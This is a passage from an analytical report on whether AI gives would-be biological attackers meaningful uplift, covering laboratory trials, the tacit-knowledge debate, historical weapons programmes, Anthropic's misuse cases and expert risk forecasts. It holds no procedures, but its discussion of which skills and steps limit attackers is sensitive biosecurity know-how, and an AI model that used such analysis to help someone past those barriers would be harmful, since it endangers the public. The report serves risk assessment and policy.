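The trial also made success harder than it might be elsewhere, because participants had 156 hours in total, could not study between sessions, and could not ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer to give participants enough time to finish. In a longer trial, AI's advantage might shrink if AI mostly makes people faster, because the internet group could catch up, but it might grow if AI gets people past steps where they would otherwise give up.

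### The missing trial of 2026 models

The AI systems in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which Transformer covered in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That finding predates this year's models. Their success also doesn't by itself show that the AI made the difference, because some of Active Site's participants succeeded at hard tasks with only the internet.

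Developers have begun to test whether a model can run laboratory work without a person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation, conducted entirely in simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a laboratory workflow with harmless organisms by itself. The evaluation can show whether the model plans the work sensibly, but it involves no beginners and no physical equipment.

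Wet-lab trials are scarce partly because they take much longer than a product launch allows. Companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, including design, ethical approval and recruitment. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR.

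Money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can organise such trials, which is the main constraint according to the METR post. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the benchmark of biology research skills. Adding another AI model costs little once a trial has participants and a laboratory.

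It proposes large trials about every six months, each covering several models, with quicker benchmark tests in between. The trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do. Under this plan, a company might release a model before anyone had tested it in a laboratory, and tighten its safeguards later if a trial found a problem. That may be tolerable for a model the company runs on its own computers, but it doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the company can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

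The METR post also warns that even a good trial may underestimate what a model will eventually let people do. Participants may still be learning to use the model when the trial ends, and other companies may take months to build useful tools on top of it. The post advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. The filters that now screen for dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and a company that waited for an alarming result would have to do that work while the model was already in use or hold back its release.

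## Do hands-on skill and coordination make partial help harmless?

The Active Site trial gave beginners an equipped laboratory and did not ask them to combine the separate tasks into one project. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks most of the difficulty lies in what tests like this leave out. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the old American and Soviet weapons programmes, and her account of their work is the best argument that partial help matters little. It gives good reason to believe that biological weapons are hard to make even with excellent written instructions, but it doesn't show that AI's help is harmless. Most of the evidence comes from large organisations of decades ago, and in the example she describes most fully, a lack of know-how delayed the work but did not prevent it.

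### Instructions without the people who wrote them

Since the 1980s, analysts have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, lists DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as earlier examples and AI as the latest. In her view, analysts keep mistaking access to instructions for the ability to carry them out.

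Her main example is a Soviet weapon designed at an institute in Russia and produced at a separate site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The Stepnogorsk staff received samples and extensive written protocols but could not make the weapon from them. They took five years to produce it, and filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site's own equipment, expertise and surroundings took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

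Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions is in much the same position as the Stepnogorsk staff before the visit, but has far less training. Unlike a written protocol, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, so the comparison isn't exact. Much of the dispute is about how close a chatbot comes to replacing the visiting team.

In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics that shows why this question is hard to settle. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western physicists thought the Soviets had made them up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread, and Western laboratories used animal grease. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist showed British colleagues that the Soviets had used oil from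 their own skin. The British team then needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

The trick fits in one sentence, so a chatbot could pass it on if anyone had written it down, but it couldn't pass on the year of practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks the demonstration helped, because people keep trying when they have seen that something works.

### Knowledge that no single person has

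Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge consists of tips an expert could write down if asked, but argues that much of it doesn't, contrary to how some analysts treat it. Individuals have skills they may not know they have. Teams develop communal knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits and ways of arranging work can also help or hinder people in learning from one another.

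After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old facilities so that they would not take their skills abroad. In the Hear This Idea interview, she says this was sensible where individuals held the important knowledge, but that where teams held it, the payments kept the teams together and preserved the knowledge that most worried her.

She also argues that novices can't tell good AI advice from bad. The study by Zhang and colleagues supports her, finding that novices often overruled correct answers from a model. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, since a person who can't check advice does well enough by trusting a model that is nearly always right. Her other point is that even perfect instructions don't give the reader laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust a procedure to local conditions.

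### Joining the stages together

Most assessments of AI look at whether it could help someone design or make an agent, which is an early part of the process. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that an agent is not yet a weapon. Each later stage requires different skills and exposes living material to new conditions that can ruin it. Both the American and Soviet programmes had material fail partway through, and sometimes they could not solve the problem.

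A programme can fail even with every part it appears to need if it integrates them poorly. Libya and Iraq both obtained uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the machines stayed in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. She supports export controls partly because a secret programme that has to buy from several sources may end up with incompatible equipment, and its staff then have to do extra research to make up for it.

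Secrecy adds to the problem. To avoid detection, managers divide the work and limit what each person knows, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague has the answer. Managers also choose people for their loyalty. In South Africa's programme, a dentist with no expertise in biology ran one facility because the head of the programme trusted him, and Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones.

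This argument concerns how likely success is, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim that AI could never contribute to a weapon. In the interview, she asks for estimates of how much a given technology would help (nothing, half a percent or 10%) and agrees that even 10% would be a lot. Poor integration would make the overall chance of success small, but help with another stage would still multiply that chance. Her evidence is therefore stronger support for a low starting risk than for the idea that AI can't increase it.

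### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. It had money, dedicated members and strong motivation, but it never caused mass casualties with biological weapons. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that cults may be especially bad at developing them, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere makes sound scientific judgement difficult.

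A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, interviewed former members of the cult and described similar problems. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the cult's leaders took part in the daily work and often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, but their occasional actions disrupted the work so badly that the cult shelved its weapons programmes several times.

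Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees the same pattern in Iraq and the Soviet Union, where the threat of an inspection could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents. She therefore wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention even if inspectors never catch anyone violating it.

Aum's failure is less reassuring if the next group would avoid its mistakes. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* attributes the cult's struggles as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. The host of Hear This Idea similarly suggests to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that if past programmes failed because of bad managers, a good one might succeed. She replies that secrecy would hamper even competent people, because it pushes any leader to put loyalty first. That is plausible for a large programme, but less so for two or three people who already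 trust each other.

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that the cult kept going despite repeated failures, and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. He suggests that failed attacks may be a warning of more successful ones. Technical difficulty therefore protects the public less well if people who fail are free to try again.

One failure is very little evidence about the odds, because a group like Aum with an even chance of success would still fail half the time. Bleek counts only one other known non-government effort to make and spread a weapon of this type, the letters sent to American journalists and members of Congress in 2001, which killed five people. The US Department of Justice concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory who had acted alone.

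That case counts against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that no single person can have all the knowledge required, at least for an attack much smaller than the ones state programmes planned. It isn't evidence about novices, because the scientist had long experience and a working laboratory.

### The call to study the whole chain

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues made a similar complaint about the research on AI. They knew of no experiment that connected obtaining information to the later steps of getting materials, doing the laboratory work and causing harm, and they wanted studies of the whole chain. They also wanted researchers to pay more attention to models built specifically for biology and to use proper comparison groups.

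They concluded that the available evidence did not show that the models of the time meaningfully increased risk compared with the internet. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that they were not dismissing the risk and that their findings were not conclusive about later models. Four of the thirteen authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have a commercial interest in how strictly governments regulate such models.

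The evidence behind the verdict was thin. It came mainly from the MIT class exercise, the first RAND and OpenAI trials, and an Anthropic test that reported minor uplift but not whether it was significant.

Two later studies of written work, Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial and the UK AI Security Institute's protocol study, showed that AI now adds measurably to what people can find online.

OpenAI argued in 2024 that its o1 models could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat because doing so requires "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace" (quoted by Peppin and colleagues). The Active Site result fits that argument, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, had held many of the participants back.

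Experts still describe the overall evidence cautiously. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called it limited and contested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published four months later, went somewhat further, stating that AI can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and that models can now help people troubleshoot in real time over video and audio. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still listed limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

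The 2024 conclusion is therefore out of date, although nobody has proved the opposite. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, and nobody should, because testing the whole chain would be an attempt to make a weapon. Governments therefore can't expect direct evidence about the whole chain, but researchers can test harmless versions of separate parts or combine estimates in a risk model, as Righetti does.

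### The case that the barrier is lower

Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments are falsely reassuring partly because they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to carry out complex syntheses and build a bomb. From his case and past efforts to document work with viruses, they list the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can describe them in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a weapon.

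The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers judged the guidance in conversation, and no novice tried to follow it. They also chose the questions themselves, whereas a novice wouldn't know what to ask. In the Active Site trial, models newer than the ones they used often gave beginners wrong advice.

Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) make a more careful argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. These SecureBio scientists, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, object to using “tacit knowledge” for everything from handling basic instruments to an expert's intuition. They rank the skills by how long each takes to learn.

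| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common problems | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing problems that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basic skills, they point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international competition in biological engineering each year.

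Nearly all those students had teachers, a working laboratory and no need to hide, so the numbers show that basic skills are common, but not that a person could easily learn them alone and in secret. In the Active Site trial, most beginners, who had no teacher, managed the warm-up task, but very few completed all the core ones. That fits the estimates in the table fairly well, since the core tasks required people to choose a method and find out why it had failed.

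Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is also consistent with the months to years that Jia and colleagues allow for learning this kind of skill, since the staff at Stepnogorsk spent three years adapting a process to their site. The two sides disagree more about whether a dangerous result requires the skills that are slow to learn than about how long those skills take. Outsiders can't easily check SecureBio's answer, because a full defence of it would have to describe the simplest route to such a result.

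If SecureBio is right, AI may add little to basic manual skills, because people can already learn them without it. But help with planning would then be more dangerous, because more of the people who received it could do the laboratory work.

### What AI might replace

Other writers disagree in similar ways. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, argues that language models can help substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from working with a mentor, not from reading, and that they include remembering how things should feel and look. Revill and Jefferson fall between these positions, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Video is an obvious example, given how much Active Site's participants valued YouTube.

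At least one limit on how AI can help with lab work has already shifted. The host of Hear This Idea asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley whether she would worry about an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and say whether they were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that judgement. Models have since outperformed experts on the UK AI Security Institute's questions about pictures. Answering a question about a photograph is easier than watching over an experiment for weeks, but it uses some of the same visual judgement.

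AI may also be able to replace part of communal knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use AI as a bridge into neighbouring fields. A biologist who would once have needed a colleague from another speciality could ask a model instead. The model would not know the habits of a particular team or laboratory, so it would replace the colleague's general expertise but not the shared experience of people who have worked together for years.

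AI help could also ease a group's trade-off between loyal members and skilled ones. A group that cannot recruit a skilled outsider without risking betrayal might get some of the same advice from a chatbot. How much depends on the model's safeguards and on whether the developer notices what the group is asking.

### Do lessons from state programmes apply to small groups?

State programmes had great advantages over any small group, including money, buildings, years of political support and recruits from the best universities. Even so, veterans of the American programme told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about the agents they worked with. At one new Soviet facility, leading civilian scientists spent five years learning the specialised work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. If such people found it this hard, an untrained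 group would seem to have no chance.

This reasoning works for obstacles that both kinds of programme face, but not for those that come from size or ambition. Living material is just as unpredictable for a small group, which also has nobody from the original laboratory to consult in person. But a military programme had to produce large, dependable stocks that soldiers could store and use on command, and it had to move processes from research institutes to factories. A group that wanted only to cause an outbreak or frighten people would not have to meet those standards.

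Coordination also gets easier as a group shrinks. In a project with n people, the number of pairs who might need to share what they know is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, while five people form only 10. The group of five has far less to coordinate, but it also covers fewer specialities, so a gap in one person's knowledge is more likely to be a gap in the whole group's. A person working alone doesn't have to integrate their work with anyone else's, but their lack of breadth is a very large problem.

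The historical evidence may therefore overstate or understate the difficulty, depending on a group's aim. The Soviet experience is more relevant when that aim is closer to a military weapon. For a much smaller attack, some of the stages that troubled the Soviet programme may be easier or unnecessary, but the group would still have to do skilled work with living material.

The technology has also changed since Stepnogorsk, whose staff had no internet, instructional videos or AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new tools create new problems, which take expertise to solve. A former student of hers found that even a standard laboratory machine automated only one step of its process and left people to deal with the problems it caused. This is a good reason to expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its test scores suggest, but not to think they won't arrive.

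A slow project is also easier to catch. Suppose a secret project has a 20% chance of discovery each year. If it takes five years, its chance of staying hidden is 33% (0.8⁵). If AI shortens the desk work enough to save one year, that chance rises by a quarter, to 41% (0.8⁴), without improving anyone's hands-on skill. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that when the barrier is the time a project takes, partial help can lower it.

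### Does success in chemistry carry over to biology?

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical skills without a team or a teacher. But he is only one person, and people know about him because he succeeded. Nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and failed.

Brent and McKelvey's inference from chemistry to biology would have given the wrong answer about Aum Shinrikyo, the nearest thing to a direct comparison. The cult failed with biology but succeeded in making a nerve gas, and its attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people. Danzig, presenting the study of the cult, said that an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas growing living organisms requires "a hands-on feel".

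The same comparison shows that bad organisation can't be the whole reason the cult's biological programme failed, because the chemical programme had the same head, secrecy and paranoia, and it worked. Bad organisation may still have done more damage to the biological programme, because unpredictable work depends more on people admitting mistakes. The comparison is weakened by the fact that different people did the two kinds of work. Danzig noted that the cult's chief biologist had trained in a different branch of biology from the one the work required.

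### How to tell a low barrier from a high one

The examples each side favours can't settle the dispute, because the other side can explain them too. Harmless experiments for which the two views predict different results would provide better evidence. As the essay *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (February 2026) puts it, what counts is what a person can do at the laboratory bench under realistic constraints.

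A trial could add a third group that has a human mentor. Suppose 10% of people with only the internet complete a task, compared with 60% of those with a mentor. If 15% of people with AI complete it, AI has supplied a tenth of what the mentor did:

(15 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.1

If 50% of the people with AI complete the task, AI has supplied four-fifths of the benefit of a good teacher. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view implies that this share will be near the low end and rise little as models improve, while the Belfer Center's view implies that it will be high. A two-group trial can't measure the share because it doesn't show whether a good teacher would have helped the people who failed with AI.

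Longer trials could also be informative. If SecureBio's estimates are right, many beginners who fail at eight weeks should succeed within several months without a mentor. If practice alone isn't enough, their success rate should level off early. It would also help to know where people get stuck once they have correct advice. On the high-barrier view, people using better models would still fail, but at the lab work rather than because of bad advice.

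To test integration, organisers could require participants to use their own result from one harmless task as the starting point for the next. If far fewer people finished the joined version than the separate tasks, that would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Researchers could also repeat the Stepnogorsk experience on a small scale by sending a harmless procedure to several established laboratories. Some would get only the written protocol, others would get the protocol and an AI model, and the rest would get a visit from a member of the original team. Comparing how long the laboratories took would show how much of the visitor's help AI can provide.

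Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that American research bodies study what scientists can do with AI in their ordinary work, what goes wrong and how they deal with it. Such studies would cost less than a large trial and could run continuously, but they would mostly cover people who already have the skills that novices lack.

The fact that no AI-assisted attack has succeeded doesn't show which of the two views is right. Nobody knows how many people have tried, and if only a few have, they would probably all have failed even if the barrier were fairly low.

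## Whose chances would change most, and how large could the added risk be?

Partial help would probably do most for people with some scientific training who lack one or two of the skills they need, because experts have less to gain and novices need more help than AI has so far been able to give. The size of the added risk is much harder to judge. In the largest survey on the question, the median expert put the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. AI can now do that, but the experts had very little evidence for either number.

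### Novices, graduates, experts and states

States are the smallest and most capable group. Righetti cites estimates by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme, Iraq $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. A government with such a budget can hire specialists and doesn't need a chatbot to explain the basics, though AI might speed up its research or help it design something new. Nearly all states have renounced these weapons by treaty, and a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. These are reasons for restraint, but they don't guarantee it, since the Soviet Union joined the treaty and kept its programme.

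A state could also act through a proxy. *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists proxies with secret state support among the greatest future threats, along with insiders and unethical tinkerers. Such a proxy might have some of a state's resources but fewer of its reasons for restraint.

Experts outnumber states but are still few. The 2001 anthrax letters show that a trained insider can be the threat and may need no help from AI. Such cases seem to be rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and most rated the risk as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. However, they were judging people much like themselves, and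 few scientists would notice if a colleague were planning misuse.

People with a science degree but little laboratory experience far outnumber experts, and even more people have no science degree. Righetti has published estimates for all three groups, but they cover only people acting alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. In the scenario with strong AI help, an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to make a virus in a laboratory, and AI also helps people write attack plans that experts consider satisfactory.

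| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work now | Could do it with strong AI help | Attempts a year by people who could do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.009, rising to 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.006, rising to 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002, rising to 0.04 |

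The last column is the number of people multiplied by the share who could do the work and by Righetti's estimate of the share who would try each year. For example, 150,000 biologists × 20% × 0.3 per million gives 0.009 attempts a year. The total for the three groups rises from 0.017 to 0.19 attempts a year, or from about one every 59 years to one every five years. Many attempts would still fail, because the police might catch the person or the disease might not spread.

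Biologists with doctorates make about half of these attempts before AI and a tenth after it, while graduates' share rises from about a third to more than two-thirds. The number of attempts by the biologists only doubles, because a fifth of these biologists could already do the work and Righetti doesn't expect AI to make any more of them want to try. The share of graduates who could do the work rises elevenfold and the share who would try doubles, so the number of attempts by graduates rises 22-fold.

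Righetti's scenario assumes a large rise in graduates' ability, so this doesn't show that AI will help them most. In the Active Site trial, where most participants were undergraduates, AI did not raise the share who finished the core tasks. The result depends just as much on the estimates of intent. Righetti assumes that a biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try as another science graduate. If the two were equally likely to try, the biologists would make a tenth of the attempts before AI instead of half.

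After allowing for failures, Righetti estimates that the extra AI help would raise the yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths, from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody added further protections. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it. Righetti suggests treating the original estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI systems, because it leaves out states and larger groups.

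### When numbers outweigh skill

Sandberg and Nelson asked in 2020 whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater danger. The model in *Who Should We Fear More* is a chain of N steps that leads from an intention to a biological event. An actor has to pass every step, and the steps are independent. Two assumptions do most of the work:

- An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply over a middle range and levels off near 1 for powerful ones.
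- Power follows a *power law*, a pattern in which a few actors have a great deal and most have very little. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in power makes actors rarer by the same factor.

If n(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) is their chance of passing one step, the expected number of successes from actors at that level is

n(x) × s(x)ᴺ

As x increases, the first factor falls and the second rises. Which one matters more depends on the number of steps. As an imaginary example, suppose 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try once.

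| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors | Powerful actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 98% |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 | 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 | 40% |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 | 7% |

If an attack requires five or six steps, a successful one would probably come from one of the ten powerful actors, even though weak actors outnumber them 10,000 to one. If it requires four, it would more likely come from a weak actor. Sandberg and Nelson's curves lead them to the same conclusions. They find that the expected perpetrator of an attack is a powerful actor, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

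An AI system that completed one step for everybody would shorten the chain in the example from five steps to four. That would multiply weak actors' expected successes by ten and powerful actors' by only 1.1. So help with a single step could change who the likely attacker is as well as how likely an attack is. The example exaggerates this effect because all its steps are equally hard. If AI completed an easy step and left the hardest one in place, weak actors would gain much less.

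The S-shaped curve, the power law, the independence of the steps and their number are all assumptions, and small changes to them can reverse the answer. With a million weak actors instead of 100,000, the weak would already lead at five steps, with ten expected successes against 5.9. Nobody can count would-be attackers by ability accurately enough to rule out a tenfold error. The model also treats power as one quantity, but a chatbot may give a person knowledge without money, equipment or patience. The conclusion about the likely perpetrator assumes that an event has happened, so it doesn't show how likely an event is.

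### Do novice trials warn too late?

Most of the trials and company thresholds concern novices. Some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong focus, because AI will make a difference sooner for people who need help with only one part of the work. A trained person knows what to ask, notices many errors and can already do much of the work. By the time AI can guide a beginner through a whole project, it may have been helping partly trained people for years.

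Suppose a project needs three skills, and AI has a probability q of making up for each skill a person lacks, independently of the others. A person who lacks one skill succeeds with probability q, and a person who lacks all three succeeds with probability q³. When q is small, the person who lacks one skill is far more likely to succeed.

| q | Success rate, one skill missing | Success rate, all three missing | Novices who add as much risk as one person with one gap |
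|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 1.2 |

If q is 30%, three in ten people with a single gap would succeed. A trial that gave AI to 50 novices would produce one or two successes on average, with a 25% chance of none. Its organisers would probably report no significant effect. A developer that waited for a clear result from novices before adding protections would therefore act late.

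The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Experts who could already do everything also gain nothing from AI. It would take 1/q² novices to add as much risk as one person with a single gap (last column of the table), or 11 novices if q is 30%. If the would-be attackers included 100 novices for every person with one gap, novices would account for 90% of the expected successes, even though a trial could easily miss their 2.7% success rate.

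Both sides can be right, because novices could make up most of the risk even if trials with novices are slow to detect it. The argument based on the number of novices fails if they need a skill that AI can't supply at all, so the dispute about tacit knowledge matters for deciding whom to test.

The evidence that trained people gain more is suggestive at best. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, experts gained more than students, but the experts used a version of the model that refused less. Anthropic's 2026 trials with biologists tested written work. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which experienced biologists do physical laboratory work with and without AI.

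Such a trial is harder to design than one with beginners, because a biologist three years out of a doctorate differs greatly from one with twenty years of practice. Organisers could address this by having every participant do two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, with half using AI first. They would then measure the average difference between each person's two results, so the two groups wouldn't need to be equally skilled. They would still have to find two equally hard tasks and prevent what people learn in the first from affecting how they do in the second.

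People with partial training, such as recent biology graduates, may be the most useful group to study. They greatly outnumber experts, and they are more likely than novices to lack only one or two of the things they would need.

### Scientists who used Claude for disputed research

Trials can show what people can do with AI, but not who is trying to use it for harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before.

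The users in all five cases were working scientists. Their research was *dual-use*, meaning that the same results could be used for medicine or a weapon. Anthropic could not establish which purpose the scientists intended, and says it does not assert that they meant harm. It did not name the institutions or countries. It banned the accounts it linked to the cases, but people behind one of them regained access within days.

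Anthropic found the cases suspicious because the users had hidden that they were in places where it doesn't offer its service, some of the work had government support, and one researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. A scientist in a country without access to Claude has to hide their location to use it for anything, including cancer research, and governments pay for a lot of ordinary science. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian work.

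The cases also can't show uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without Claude. The help varied a lot. In one case the scientist used only Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That would save a scientist a good deal of time, but the application may never win funding or lead to an experiment. Because the users were already trained, the cases provide no evidence about novices.

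Anthropic takes these cases as evidence that researchers connected with states of concern want to use its models for dual-use work and will break its rules to do so. It doesn't present them as a sign that an AI-assisted attack is near. This reading seems fair, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld the necessary details. The company chose the cases because they were notable, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such use is.

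The cases support the argument for paying attention to trained users. Anthropic had designed its biological filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and it concluded that no filter can reliably identify a scientist's intent from a technical request.

### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked for numerical estimates of the risk from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. The experts included heads of leading laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

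Williams and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how those estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026, and if governments and companies put certain protections in place.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
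| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the protections in place | 0.4% |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold, or 1.2 percentage points. Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the rise amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The protections came in two parts. Leading AI models would have to remain closed, with safeguards against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous answers. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought that together these would bring the risk down from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase:

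(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

The experts thought that protections working as intended across all the major economies could prevent most of the added risk, even if AI became very helpful to non-experts. Their judgement does not measure the protections that exist now.

### How far to trust the numbers

The same people badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This error doesn't mean that their risk estimates were wrong too, but it makes the 1.5% hard to interpret. Someone who expects an ability to arrive in the 2030s, and has to imagine it in early 2026, may picture AI advancing rapidly in every respect. Their estimate would then include the danger from those other advances,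 not just from a model that does well on one test.

The next survey suggests that something like this happened. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question later in 2025, after o3 had met the condition, the median was still 0.3%. If forecasters had applied the earlier estimate consistently, the median would have been closer to 1.5%. The two groups differed, and the later one may have counted on protections that companies had added by then. A high score on a written test may also have alarmed people less once a model had achieved one and no disaster had followed.

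The surveys agree closely when they use a more direct measure of danger, success at laboratory work. Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk at 1.3% if half the participants in a repeat of the Active Site trial completed the core tasks. The earlier experts put it at 1.25% if half of non-experts succeeded in making a virus. Forecasts tied to laboratory performance may therefore be steadier than those tied to test scores.

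But these three sources aren't independent of each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both surveys, and Righetti co-authored the earlier one and used forecasting data as one of the model's inputs. Their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but people can converge by adjusting to the group as well as by learning from better information. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18% at first and 0.10% after seeing the results, lower than the whole group's. That is a reason to lean towards the lower estimates,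 though skill at predicting an eight-week experiment may not carry over to predicting an epidemic.

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than experts in the field did. It is hard to know which group to believe. Experts know more about the subject, but people who think a danger is serious are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

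Forecasters can't improve these estimates in the usual way, by finding out when they were wrong. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year (0.997¹⁰), and 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower number.

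## When do developers treat partial help as dangerous, and what protections follow?

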